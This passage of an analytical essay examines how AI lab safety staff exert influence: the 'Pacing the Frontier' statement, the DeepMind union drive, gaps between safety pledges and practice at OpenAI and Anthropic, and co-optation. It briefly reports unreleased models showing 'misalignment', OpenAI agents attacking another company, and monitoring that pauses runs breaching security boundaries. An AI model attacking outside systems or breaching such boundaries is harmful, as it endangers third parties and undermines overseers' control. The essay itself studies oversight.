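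The signers included unusually senior staff, among them Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and four more of its co-founders; OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and its chief research officer, Mark Chen; Meta AI's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao; and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon. Evan Hubinger, Joe Carlsmith, Neel Nanda and Rohin Shah signed, as did Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic six weeks later. Recruiters, salespeople and a content producer also signed.

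The signatories agreed on the request but on little else. Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Dylan Moore, who works on robotics there, wanted the United States to keep its lead and avoid slowing down while competitors advanced. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he thought a planned attempt would be better than an improvised one. The total number of signatories is therefore not a count of people who favour slowing AI.

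### Whether the statement cost the labs anything

Mowshowitz reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, which makes it doubtful that their staff had put them under any pressure. The companies could look responsible without delaying a product, and the US government would have to do the work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from AI, called the text "softpedaling". He objected that its opening line, which says only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", described a serious risk of destroying civilisation too mildly.

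The companies' next actions give this objection some support. By mid-August OpenAI had paused some work and both labs had slowed the release of some models, but neither was stopping, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). OpenAI's pause was a real sacrifice, but Altman's explanation around that time was that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment", and he could have said the same if nobody had signed anything.

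The signers' best reply is that they asked for the right thing, even though asking required little sacrifice. If no lab can realistically slow down alone, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), then asking one employer to do so would achieve little, and only a government can hold every lab to the same rules. Mowshowitz agreed that the text was soft, but thought it went about as far as it could without losing signers. A blunter letter might have had 200 signatures, with none from a chief executive.

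Some signers also valued the list of names itself. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, hoped it would create common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows something and knows that the others know it too. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, expected coordination to become possible once people at the various labs, and in China and the United States, saw that the others also thought they needed to slow down. A letter could plausibly matter in this way without requiring anyone to give anything up at first. Signing would become more demanding if a government proposed a limit with a date attached, because a lab would then have to either support it or explain why its chief executive signed.

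A chief executive's signature also makes the other signatures harder to interpret, because signing beside one's boss takes little courage and some people may do it to fit in. Yet 267 of the first 1,134 signers, nearly a quarter, stayed anonymous even though the request was mild. They may have feared managers less senior than those on the list, or attention from strangers or the government.

### The Google employees' letter

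In April 2026 more than 600 Google employees, including directors and vice presidents, wrote to the company's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, urging him to keep Google's AI out of classified military work. They wanted AI to benefit humanity rather than be used in "inhumane or extremely harmful ways", according to Gizmodo's *DeepMind Workers Vote to Unionize Following Google’s Pentagon AI Deal*. News of Google's contract with the Pentagon broke the next day, and the company defended it as responsible support for national security.

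A similar protest worked in 2018, when Google eventually abandoned Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, after thousands of employees signed a petition against it and several resigned. *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026) reports that current and former staff blame the loss of leverage since then on cost-cutting, spending on AI and layoffs. These changes are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The 2026 letter had far fewer signers, rivals had accepted similar contracts, and the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for refusing. The letter also came too late to influence the negotiations much.

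One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that staff leverage had never been "very direct" and had always consisted of pointing out a problem and making a controversial project not worth continuing. On that view, 600 signatures give staff little leverage unless the signers might also stop working, because Google could otherwise note their objection and keep their labour. Comparing the Google letter with *Pacing the Frontier* suggests a trade-off for organisers. A company may endorse a request that requires little of it but reject one that would lose it a large customer, even when directors and vice presidents sign. Two cases can't establish a rule, though, especially as one concerned military contracts and the other the pace of research.

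### The DeepMind union

Some DeepMind staff in London hoped that a union would give them more lasting leverage than a letter. In May 2026 the Communication Workers Union (CWU) and Unite asked Google to recognise them as representatives of DeepMind's UK staff. Only CWU members at DeepMind had voted on seeking recognition, and 98% of them backed it. Because these voters had already joined a union, the result is weak evidence of what other employees wanted. Headlines nevertheless said that DeepMind workers had voted to unionise. Google replied that there had been "no vote to unionize", which was correct for the staff as a whole.

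The members wanted Google to restore its pledge not to develop AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. They also wanted an independent ethics body and an individual right to refuse work on moral grounds. Unlike Turner's proposed review board, the right of refusal would not depend on a senior executive's support.

On 19 May Google declined to recognise the unions voluntarily but agreed to talks through Acas, Britain's state-backed conciliation service. A Google spokesperson called this "a standard next step" and said the company valued "direct dialogue" with employees (Muvija M, 2026, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*). The CWU welcomed the offer and predicted a formal ballot within months (CWU, 2026, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks*). If talks fail, unions can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee,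 a public body that can force an employer to recognise them.

*DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports that that ballot had not yet taken place on 1 December. If most voters say yes, the union will negotiate for about 1,200 people. The organisers hope more than half the staff will vote, since a low turnout would make the result easier for managers to dismiss.

Even a large victory might not give staff a say over military contracts. A union that wins recognition through the committee gains the legal right to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, according to the UK government's *Statutory recognition guidance on Part I of Schedule A1*. Google could agree to discuss more, but the law doesn't require it to, and Steinhorn's sources say DeepMind's managers now argue that contracts and technologies are outside the negotiations. A recognised union would still give staff an organisation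 that the company can't easily close down, unlike the internal mailing lists it closed after 2018. The law also helps unions recruit. After Parliament gave unions a right to enter workplaces, Google agreed in November to let another union, Prospect, recruit at its UK offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

The organisers are counting mainly on researchers being hard to replace. They told Steinhorn that this is why DeepMind has had no layoffs in years, and that managers have been "timid" in opposing them. Sofia Liguori, a former DeepMind researcher who took part in the union drive, said that AI companies could not withstand a strike by the people who maintain their models. These are claims by people trying to win a vote, and nobody has tested them with a strike. They also don't contradict Nolan's sources, because layoffs elsewhere at Google can weaken the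 bargaining position of most employees without weakening that of a few hundred researchers. Some organisers want to act soon, before companies can say that AI has made researchers replaceable too.

### Researchers' influence on OpenAI's politics

OpenAI provides stronger evidence that staff can change what a lab does. Researchers and other employees told Curi that they had helped move the company from resisting regulation and pro-regulation candidates to working with lawmakers in several states. By October 2026, OpenAI had backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a bill on independent audits in California. Its president, Greg Brockman, had also dropped a plan to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had openly criticised.

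The donation is the more specific case, because staff had objected to that group in particular. But Curi gives no explanation from Brockman, and the decision may not have resulted from the criticism that preceded it. On the state bills, she relies on employees who say they helped. People tend to overrate their part in a decision they wanted, and these employees may not know what lawyers and lobbyists were advising at the same time.

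OpenAI explained the change differently. A spokesperson told Curi that there was "a lot of debate" inside the company, but that its policy positions ultimately depended on what it was seeing in its own technology and how quickly capabilities were advancing. Staff may still have influenced those positions, because executives learn what the technology can do partly from researchers, who can choose which results to bring to them and how urgently to describe them. That would be issue selling, even if the executives believed they were responding to the facts.

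A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that the company no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed, calling OpenAI an incredible partner and pointing to an accord it had recently signed with the president. The complaint gives the employees' account some support, since the source disliked the result and had no reason to flatter them. But someone annoyed that a company has changed sides may prefer to blame its staff rather than accept that the company changed its mind, and Curi does not say how the source knew what had happened inside OpenAI.

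She found similar friction at Anthropic. Researchers there complicated the company's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon, and several staff publicly endorsed Coxon's criticisms without leaving. However, the day before her article appeared, OpenAI dismissed the three safety researchers whose case is still disputed, saying they had mishandled sensitive information.

### Staff pressure or public backlash

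Political backlash against AI and scrutiny of safety incidents were also growing in the same months. Sources close to the companies told Curi that executives had responded by coming to see some regulation as inevitable, and that they preferred shaping the rules to fighting all of them. OpenAI might therefore have backed both state bills even if no researcher had spoken out.

The timing of OpenAI's softer position on regulation can't show which of the likely causes mattered, because the Hugging Face break-in alarmed staff and the public at once and also gave OpenAI new information about its own models. Comparing companies would help more. If public backlash was the main cause, labs with quiet staff should have softened their positions about as much as OpenAI did. If staff pressure mattered, the change should be larger where researchers were outspoken and hard to replace, and it should address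 their particular complaints. Nobody seems to have made this comparison, and with only a handful of frontier labs it could not be conclusive.

The two pressures may also work together. A resignation over lobbying does more damage to a company that voters and lawmakers already distrust, so backlash strengthens researchers' threats to leave. This would fit Rakova and her colleagues' finding that companies tended to act on ethical problems only under outside pressure. It would also mean researchers who influenced OpenAI in 2026 could lose much of that influence if public attention moved elsewhere, even if they remained just as hard to replace.

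## Decoupling of safety commitments from practice

Safety staff whose influence depends on public attention have good reason to get promises in writing before the attention fades. But a written rule does little to help an evaluator if managers ignore it or if following it doesn't reduce the danger, two problems that sociologists call decoupling.

### The two kinds of decoupling

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt much of their formal structure because society expects it. Having the expected departments and policies brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they help with the work. When these departments and policies would interfere with the work, an organisation can keep them for show and carry on working without following them. Managers then inspect less and rely more on good faith, since close inspection would expose the gap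 between policy and practice. Investors, officials and recruits now expect a frontier lab to have a safety framework, so a lab could publish one to satisfy them and go on setting launch dates as before.

Policy–practice decoupling occurs when an organisation does not carry out its policy. Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, added means–ends decoupling, in which the organisation carries out the policy but the policy does not serve its goal. Suppose a lab promises to test every model for its ability to help someone make a biological weapon. Skipping the tests when a launch is running late would be policy–practice decoupling. Running every test but asking only questions whose answers are in any textbook would be means–ends decoupling, because the lab would keep its promise but learn almost nothing about the danger.

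Bromley and Powell expected means–ends decoupling to become more common as outsiders demanded more accountability, because an organisation under scrutiny finds it harder to ignore its own policies. Means–ends decoupling is also hard to detect in fields where results are difficult to trace back to practices, such as AI safety. A catastrophe would be rare even if a lab's tests were useless, so several years without one are weak evidence that the tests work.

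Either kind of decoupling can occur without anyone saying something they know to be false. *Faking It or Muddling Through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that firms under identical pressures decoupled in different ways and for different reasons. Where parts of a firm responded without central coordination, the gap between policy and practice could be deliberate or unplanned. In a lab, for example, an executive might sincerely promise a safety team more chips while the managers who allocate chips keep prioritizing the next product.

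A company that openly revises a policy and then follows the new version has not decoupled policy from practice, although the new policy may be worse. A lab is also not decoupling if it runs a well-designed test but misses a dangerous ability because the model behaved unusually that day. But if the lab learns that the test regularly misses such abilities and keeps relying on it, that is means–ends decoupling.

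A reader can sort most cases by asking four questions:

1. What exactly did the company promise?
2. Who could check whether it kept the promise?
3. What did it do?
4. Did it announce any change, and did the announcement come before it departed from the promise?

If a company broke a clear promise without saying so, that is policy–practice decoupling. If it announced the change in advance, that suggests it revised the policy. The answer to the second question affects how much confidence to place in the other answers, because an absence of complaints means little if only the company could have noticed a problem. The test can rarely identify a lie, because it does not assess what executives intended.

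### The Superalignment compute pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a team called Superalignment to work out how to control AI more capable than people. OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", but disbanded the team less than a year later. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team who said it never received anything close to that amount.

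The promise covered only the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, so the amount would not grow with the company. It also did not specify a schedule. One source told Kahn that the team never learned whether to expect 20% each year, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and most of it in the fourth.

The New Yorker reported in 2026 that the team got about 1% to 2% of OpenAI's compute, on the oldest hardware, according to a summary by Tech Brew. If, for example, OpenAI had secured 1,000 units of compute by July 2023, it had promised the effort 200 units over four years. An even schedule would have provided 50 units a year, or about 42 in the roughly ten months that the team existed. At the reported percentage, the team would have received 10 to 20 units, between a quarter and a half of that. It received somewhat more if the percentage refers to OpenAI's total compute at the time, which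 was growing, but old chips do less work than new ones.

The reported figure fits the most lenient schedule, with most arriving in the fourth year, but managers' refusals make it hard to believe that OpenAI was following it. Researchers could ask for extra chips between quarterly budgets, but Kahn's sources said that executives routinely rejected this team's requests. Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, delivered the refusals, and Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, took part in the decisions. McGrew, Murati and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn.

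The sources were anonymous because they feared losing their jobs, their shares or both. All of them agreed about the compute shortfall, but they disagreed about when it began. Five said it grew worse after the board's failed attempt to remove Sam Altman in November 2023, while one said the team had lacked compute from the start. This disagreement affects the explanation for the shortfall more than the finding that it occurred.

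On the four questions, policy–practice decoupling is the best description. OpenAI made a public promise, gave the team far fewer chips than it would have received under any reading that spread them evenly over time, and did not announce a change. The team could count its chips but had no agreed formula for how many it should have. Outsiders could not check, and learned of the shortage after Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024. None of this shows that OpenAI lied in 2023. Its executives could have meant what they promised and then found a more urgent use for the chips every quarter, which would be the unplanned kind of decoupling that Crilly and colleagues describe.

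OpenAI's defenders could point out that the four years do not end until mid-2027 and that other teams took over some of the research. To settle the matter, OpenAI would have to publish how much compute those teams have used and which of their work it counts. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, responded to Leike's criticism by describing an approach that put more weight on testing models under development and less on theoretical work about future ones. That strategy may be sensible, but they explained it only after the team had gone, so the earlier shortfall cannot be treated as an openly revised commitment.

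The team had to bargain for chips, even though the pledge should have made that unnecessary. According to Kahn's sources, only Ilya Sutskever, the co-founder who led the team with Leike, had enough influence to win those arguments, and he stopped working with the team after the board crisis. The team's authority had therefore depended on one person's standing. A famous promise that the company isn't keeping may leave staff worse off than no promise, because outsiders assume the team is well supplied and have no reason to press for more.

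### The dissolution and reorganisation of OpenAI's safety teams

Superalignment was the first of four teams with a safety role that OpenAI dissolved, or reportedly dissolved, in just over two years.

| Team | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Controlling AI more capable than people | OpenAI disbanded it in May 2024 and reassigned its staff, who had numbered about 25 |
| AGI Readiness | Preparing for artificial general intelligence, AI as capable as a person | OpenAI disbanded it in October 2024 and absorbed it into other teams |
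| Mission Alignment | Promoting the company's mission | OpenAI disbanded it in early 2026 and reassigned its seven staff |
| Preparedness | Assessing and containing catastrophic risks from models | The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded it in late July 2026, which OpenAI denies |

The four closures differ in how strongly they suggest a retreat from safety. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes Mission Alignment as a team created to promote the company's stated mission, which sounds closer to communications than to testing. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) reports that OpenAI itself had described the work more ambitiously, as keeping its systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". The company called the change a routine reorganisation.

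The Preparedness case is disputed. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, repeated a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut the team and divided its work by subject among senior staff in existing teams. A day later OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." It said its research leaders for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement all reported to Saachi Jain, the head of safety. Constantin added the denial and acknowledged that she should have sought comment first. In *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026), Engadget apologised for its first version and said it now understood that the only change was that Dylan Scandinaro no longer led the team. The Financial Times did not withdraw its report.

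Both sides accept that separate leaders are responsible for separate dangers, but they disagree about whether those leaders and their staff still form a team. An outsider can't settle that from job titles. Constantin's original complaint was that no single team now had an overall view of the dangers. OpenAI's reply partly answers it, because Jain can see all the results, but it's unclear whether she has the time and staff to combine them. For instance, a model might fall just short of the danger level in both cybersecurity and self-improvement. Each specialist could correctly report that it had passed, while nobody studied what the two abilities made possible together. OpenAI would then have run its tests without fully achieving their purpose, which is means–ends decoupling.

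OpenAI explains its reorganisations as a way to build safety into development. Brockman said the latest reorganisation would bring "deeper integration between research, safety and security and model development", according to CTech's *OpenAI disbands team tasked with preparing for catastrophic AI risks*. Earlier in July, the company had merged safety and research under a new vice-president while its head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, was leaving, Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits*. This approach has some merit, since the technology-ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed fared better when they joined projects early.

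But integration also makes disagreement between safety and research less visible. When the two have separate heads, an argument over chips or dates may go up to the chief executive, whereas a single vice-president who runs both can settle it without anyone else learning of it. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI described the change as streamlining before a sale of shares. That motive has nothing to do with better testing, though OpenAI could have had both.

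Dissolving a team is not in itself decoupling, because a company can promise certain work without promising that a particular team will do it. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects the recommendations, and a committee of the board oversees those decisions. OpenAI could split the Preparedness team without breaking any of these rules. The evidence on whether the work continued is mixed. According to The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs the board committee, said that about 200 people worked on safety and that other teams were doing some of the research of Superalignment and AGI Readiness. That research could still have shrunk considerably. Tech Brew relates that when The New Yorker asked to speak to researchers working on existential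 safety, an OpenAI representative replied, "That's not, like, a thing", though the representative may simply not have recognised the term.

The public first learned of several of these changes from people outside the company or leaving it. Miles Brundage shared the news about AGI Readiness when he announced his departure, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, and journalists broke the two later stories. The reorganisations were therefore less open than a published revision, though few companies announce every change of reporting line.

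Safety staff can lose the personal relationships they rely on even in a harmless reorganisation. An evaluator can cite the same framework as before, but her new manager may also be responsible for research progress, and she has to find out again who will support her.

### Anthropic's revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic changed its written safety commitment. The 2023 version of its Responsible Scaling Policy committed the company to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever its ability to scale outpaced its ability to follow the matching safety procedures. Anthropic would have to do so even if its rivals did not. The commitment was never quite absolute, and from October 2024 the policy allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if another developer had already created a serious risk by going ahead without equivalent ones.

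Version 3.0, published in February 2026, dropped the unilateral commitment. Anthropic instead promised to delay development if it had a significant lead over its competitors and thought the risk of catastrophe was significant. The new version separated what the company would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also introduced regular reports on the risks of Anthropic's models and a public roadmap of safety goals, which the company describes as targets rather than hard commitments.

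Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time magazine that stopping model training would help no one, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were racing ahead. In the policy, Anthropic argued that if careful developers paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. When it announced the change, the company added that the science of evaluation was too immature to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that probably no company could implement some of the old policy's strongest safeguards without help from governments, which had been slow to act.

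Anthropic made this revision openly, publishing the old and new versions, explaining the difference, and not claiming that the new promise was as strong as the old one. The revision may even have prevented decoupling. A company that would be badly hurt by obeying a rule has a strong incentive to interpret every ambiguous test result so that the rule never applies, and Anthropic said many of its results were ambiguous.

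Announcing the revision openly does not make it harmless. The original promise was valuable because it would bind the company when stopping was expensive. Competition was the most predictable reason stopping would be expensive, and Anthropic knew in 2023 that it had rivals. If a lab withdraws each commitment shortly before it becomes expensive to keep, its practice will always match its policy, but the policy will never change what it does. Chris Painter of METR, who saw an early draft, told Time he worried that danger could rise gradually without any single moment that set off an alarm. Whether a pause by Anthropic alone would have made the world safer depends on how rivals would have responded, and the argument for working inside a lab is subject to the same uncertainty.

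The change weakens one kind of argument available to Anthropic's safety staff. Under the old wording, an evaluator who showed that the company lacked the required safeguards could say that the policy called for a pause. Under the new wording, she has to persuade senior managers that the risk is significant and that the company is far enough ahead to wait. Whether it is far enough ahead is a question of business strategy, on which she has no special expertise and they have the final say. The change also gives her a regular opportunity, through the risk reports, to raise concerns with people outside her own team, which is useful as long as managers approve her wording. How far outsiders can check these reports depends on how independent the reviewers are.

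### OpenAI's August 2026 pause

OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra is the best-documented case of a safety framework interrupting development. The framework has two danger levels, High and Critical. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a High model before deploying it, and those of a Critical model during development as well, even if it doesn't plan to release the model. In cybersecurity, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or devise and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a broad goal.

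On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had concluded the night before that it could not rule out this level of ability in Astra. It paused internal work on Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, but let other work on the model continue. Axios reported in *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) that the framework required the slowdown.

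Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described a wider pause. The company had stopped reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run and a significant number of Astra workloads were still on hold. OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work to the new, more secure environments first.

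The answers to the four questions are favourable here. OpenAI had promised safeguards during development, held back work that lacked them, and told the public within a day of its decision. But outsiders still depended on the company for nearly all of these facts. OpenAI said it would ask government agencies and selected AI safety organisations to test Astra's capabilities, but such tests cannot confirm which internal activities had stopped.

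Only part of the pause is evidence that the framework constrained OpenAI. The restrictions on Astra follow directly from the framework's rule about Critical models. But the two-week halt also covered other models, and OpenAI attributed it to both Astra and the Hugging Face break-in. After its agents had attacked another company, OpenAI had strong reasons to tighten security regardless of what its framework required. A better test would be a Critical result with no recent security incident and a competitor about to launch.

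The pause was also fairly short. By 1 September OpenAI was planning a broad release of Astra, with only a limited group of testers able to use its strongest cyber capabilities, according to Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*. The new safeguards may have worked quickly, or OpenAI may have been unwilling to wait longer. The framework requires OpenAI to "sufficiently minimize" the risks, but OpenAI's own leadership decides what is sufficient.

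Still, OpenAI reported high costs and delays to its research, and estimated that monitoring added roughly 20% to the compute needed to run the models it covered. The Superalignment team had asked for a share of the company's chip budget and been refused. In August, OpenAI supplied chips for the safeguards because research could not resume without them. Safety staff may therefore do better to seek rules that make their work a condition of other people's projects than to seek a guaranteed budget.

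The episode is also relevant to the dispute about the Preparedness team, because OpenAI reached its conclusion about Astra roughly a week after it had reportedly disbanded the team. Whoever was doing the evaluations could therefore still trigger the framework, but one case, soon after the change and under intense public scrutiny, cannot show that the arrangement will last.

OpenAI admitted that its earlier safeguards had left gaps. It had focused its monitoring on the activities it considered riskiest and had not covered every run in which a model used tools. It concluded that it needed an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and planned to revise the framework. A lab could therefore have followed the old framework perfectly and still left important dangers unmonitored. Bromley and Powell described this problem, and OpenAI deserves some credit for acknowledging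 it. The revision could also weaken the rules that had just delayed OpenAI's research, so its wording matters a great deal to the staff who rely on them.

The August pause strengthened the position of those staff. OpenAI paused because it could not rule out a Critical ability, so its evaluators did not have to demonstrate one. Under this reading of the framework, unfinished tests are themselves a reason to wait, whereas in the example of the three-week delay, the launch goes ahead unless the testers can make a case against it. OpenAI applied similar reasoning to its new monitoring system. When the system detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. How much authority they have in practice will depend on how managers treat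 the first person who stops an expensive training run over a false alarm.

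## Co-optation of safety staff by the company

A rule that lets safety staff stop an expensive training run does little good if they no longer want to stop it. They may be afraid of their managers, but the company may also have co-opted them, meaning that it has absorbed its critics so that they no longer threaten it.

### Selznick's study of the Tennessee Valley Authority

The sociologist Philip Selznick developed the idea of co-optation in a 1949 book about the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government agency that built dams and produced electricity and fertiliser. He defined co-optation as bringing new people into an organisation's leadership or policy-making to avert threats to its stability or existence. The TVA described itself as a partner of the valley's people, but Selznick found that it had adapted less to the people in general than to existing institutions with "the power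 to smooth or block its way", as Betz (1964) recounts in *Philip Selznick*.

Selznick distinguished sharing the symbols of power from sharing power itself. In formal co-optation, an organisation that needs to look legitimate gives people visible positions and some administrative work, but not control over decisions. In informal co-optation, it gives real influence to a group strong enough to harm it, often without announcing this. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) did both. It set up local farmers' associations that mostly helped to run its programmes, and it let agricultural colleges and their allies among the better-off farmers shape its farm policy. This second arrangement changed the TVA itself. In return for the group's support, it took their side against other federal agencies and gave up some of its plans to keep land around its reservoirs in public ownership.

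A lab shares only the symbols of power when it puts a safety researcher on a panel that meets after managers have fixed the launch date. If she can move the date, the lab has shared actual power, whatever her job title. Staff can also change the lab that absorbs them. If the OpenAI researchers who spoke to Curi are right about their influence on the company's politics, people hired to build models changed its position on regulation.

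Selznick defined co-optation more strictly than people usually do when they apply the word to AI labs. In his sense, a lab can employ evaluators without co-opting them, because most never join the leadership. He also had in mind an established organisation facing outside critics. Anthropic's founders were worried about AI themselves, so the question there is whether the business has gradually absorbed their purpose, which could happen without anyone planning it.

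### Co-optation and its neighbours

Suppose a lab hires its best-known critic, who then stops calling for slower development. The lab has co-opted him if he went quiet because he enjoyed the pay and the title, but it has honestly persuaded him if unpublished test results convinced him that his objection was mistaken. His new position is the same either way, so outsiders can only tell which happened by finding out why he changed it.

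Decoupling, the gap between policy and practice, would occur if the lab promised the critic a large team and never funded it, though he might remain as critical as ever. Safety-washing means making a company look more careful than it is, for instance by publicising his appointment while ignoring his advice. A lab can also do this through advertising, without employing any critics. Regulatory capture happens in a public agency, and would occur if the critic ran a government regulator and began to serve the labs rather than the public.

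A lab excludes a safety researcher when it stops inviting them to meetings. James Thomson, an East Asia specialist in the US government from 1961 to 1966, saw both exclusion and co-optation during the Vietnam War. He recalls in *How Could Vietnam Happen?* (Thomson, 1968) that specialists were excluded from the discussion as the war became more sensitive, while some senior doubters were co-opted, keeping their place in it but having little effect.

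Critics argue that pay, shares and status give safety staff a stake in the company, that their research drifts towards what the company can use, and that their beliefs shift to fit. They also argue that the presence of these staff gives the company credibility it has not earned. If all of this is true, hiring people who fear AI makes a lab harder to restrain. But each claim needs its own evidence, because a company could gain undeserved credibility even from staff whose beliefs had not changed.

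### Pay, shares and status

The average computer science PhD student earns about a fifth of OpenAI's median technical salary, according to Transformer. This compares students with trained staff, but it shows how much young researchers' incomes can rise when they join a lab.

Shares create a more direct conflict of interest because their price depends on the company's decisions. For example, a safety researcher might own $4 million of shares and expect a six-month pause to cut their value by 15%, or $600,000. If her public support would make the pause only one percentage point more likely, speaking up would cost her an expected $6,000, which most people in her position could afford. The expected cost would be far higher for a founder with billions of dollars in shares and a decisive vote.

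Financial calculation therefore explains caution better among executives than among junior staff. Shares probably influence a junior researcher less directly, if at all, by making the company's success feel like her own. Anthropic's founders signed *Pacing the Frontier*, but this is only weak evidence against a financial explanation, because the statement required no sacrifice from their company.

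Anthropic's stock-market listing may allow a better test. Once employees can sell their shares, researchers could compare the opinions of those who sell and those who don't. They would need to know what both groups thought beforehand, because people who already doubt the company may be quicker to sell.

Status can influence people who care little about money. Thomson admits to feeling "dignity and acceptance" when his White House boss called him his "favorite dove". He also describes an "effectiveness" trap, in which officials kept quiet about one decision to preserve their influence over the next. An evaluator could fall into the same trap by accepting a rushed test in March so that managers will listen to her in June, and then accepting another in June for the same reason. Saving influence for an important dispute is reasonable, but it has no effect on launches if she never uses it.

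The journalist Jasmine Sun told Qureshi that "doomer" had become Silicon Valley's lowest-status label, but that technical safety work seemed better protected from the stigma, partly because AI pioneers such as Geoffrey Hinton had raised the alarm. A researcher may therefore keep her colleagues' respect by looking for a technical fix but lose some of it by arguing that the company should stop. Her friends may not do much to offset this pressure, since according to Transformer it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without a handful of close friends, colleagues or partners in their own office or at a frontier lab. Still, she might lose standing in the mission community if she defended a reckless launch.

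High pay can also weaken critics who stay outside the lab. In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, the economist Albert Hirschman (1970) argued that letting only a talented few rise from a lower class can make the upper class's dominance more secure than strict separation would. His example was Tokugawa Japan, where upper-class families adopted promising children from below. A lab that hires the ablest members of a group calling for restraint may similarly leave the group with fewer people who can make its case. But some people move the other way, such as Jacob Hilton, who left OpenAI and now runs the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit.

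### What safety researchers work on

In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) provide the most systematic evidence on whether research follows commercial incentives. They collected 80 papers on developing safe AI that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024, and assigned each to the approach it fitted best.

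| Approach | Papers |
|---|---|
| Improving the human feedback used to train models | 31 |
| Interpretability | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual inputs | 10 |
| Evaluations of dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| Safety by design, such as formal proofs about a system's behaviour | 2 |
| Making models unlearn dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Model organisms, which are deliberately built examples of misbehaviour | 1 |
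| Risks from interactions between AI systems | 0 |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 |

Nearly 40% of the papers concerned human feedback, which serves both safety and sales. Delaney and colleagues considered three reasons for a company to fund safety research: a better reputation, compliance with regulation and more useful products. They did not expect these incentives to grow much for research on model organisms, interactions between AI systems or safety by design, and thought progress in these areas might be slow without outside funding.

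This is the pattern critics would expect, but it has important exceptions. Interpretability accounted for almost a quarter of the papers, although it rarely improves a product straight away. The labs also published nine papers on dangerous-capability evaluations, which can delay a launch.

The count also leaves out unpublished work, and it is unclear how this affects the pattern. To stop rivals from copying it, a company may hide a safety method that improves its models, in which case the published papers understate how much research is commercially useful. It may also hide defences that attackers could study, or not bother to write up a result.

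Even a complete count could not show that anyone's research had drifted, because a lab could produce the same distribution of topics by hiring people who already worked on human feedback. To detect drift, someone would have to follow researchers who moved from universities to labs and compare their changes of topic with those of similar researchers who stayed at universities.

The importance of some of the gaps has changed since 2024. Labs have started working on AI control, which had no papers in the count. The lack of research on interactions between AI systems looks more serious since the attack on Hugging Face. The attack also gave labs a commercial reason to study the problem, so more research on it would not show that safety staff had become more independent.

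A company can also steer research without changing what anyone wants to study. The former OpenAI employee who described the company's publication review to Transformer said that most comments from outside the research team were about how a paper would look rather than whether it was sound. A researcher who drops a project because she expects the company to block it has adapted to a restriction and might return to the project after leaving.

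### How companies absorb a problem

Companies can absorb a problem as well as the people who worry about it. Christopher Wright and Daniel Nyberg studied how five large Australian companies responded to climate change over ten years, and summarised the results in LSE Business Review's *We can't rely on corporations to save us from climate change* (2018). They describe a process with three stages:

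1. In framing, managers presented climate change as a business issue.
2. In localising, they turned it into particular measures, such as saving energy or selling greener products.
3. In normalising, they responded to market and political pressure by returning to ordinary business priorities, and their commitments shrank.

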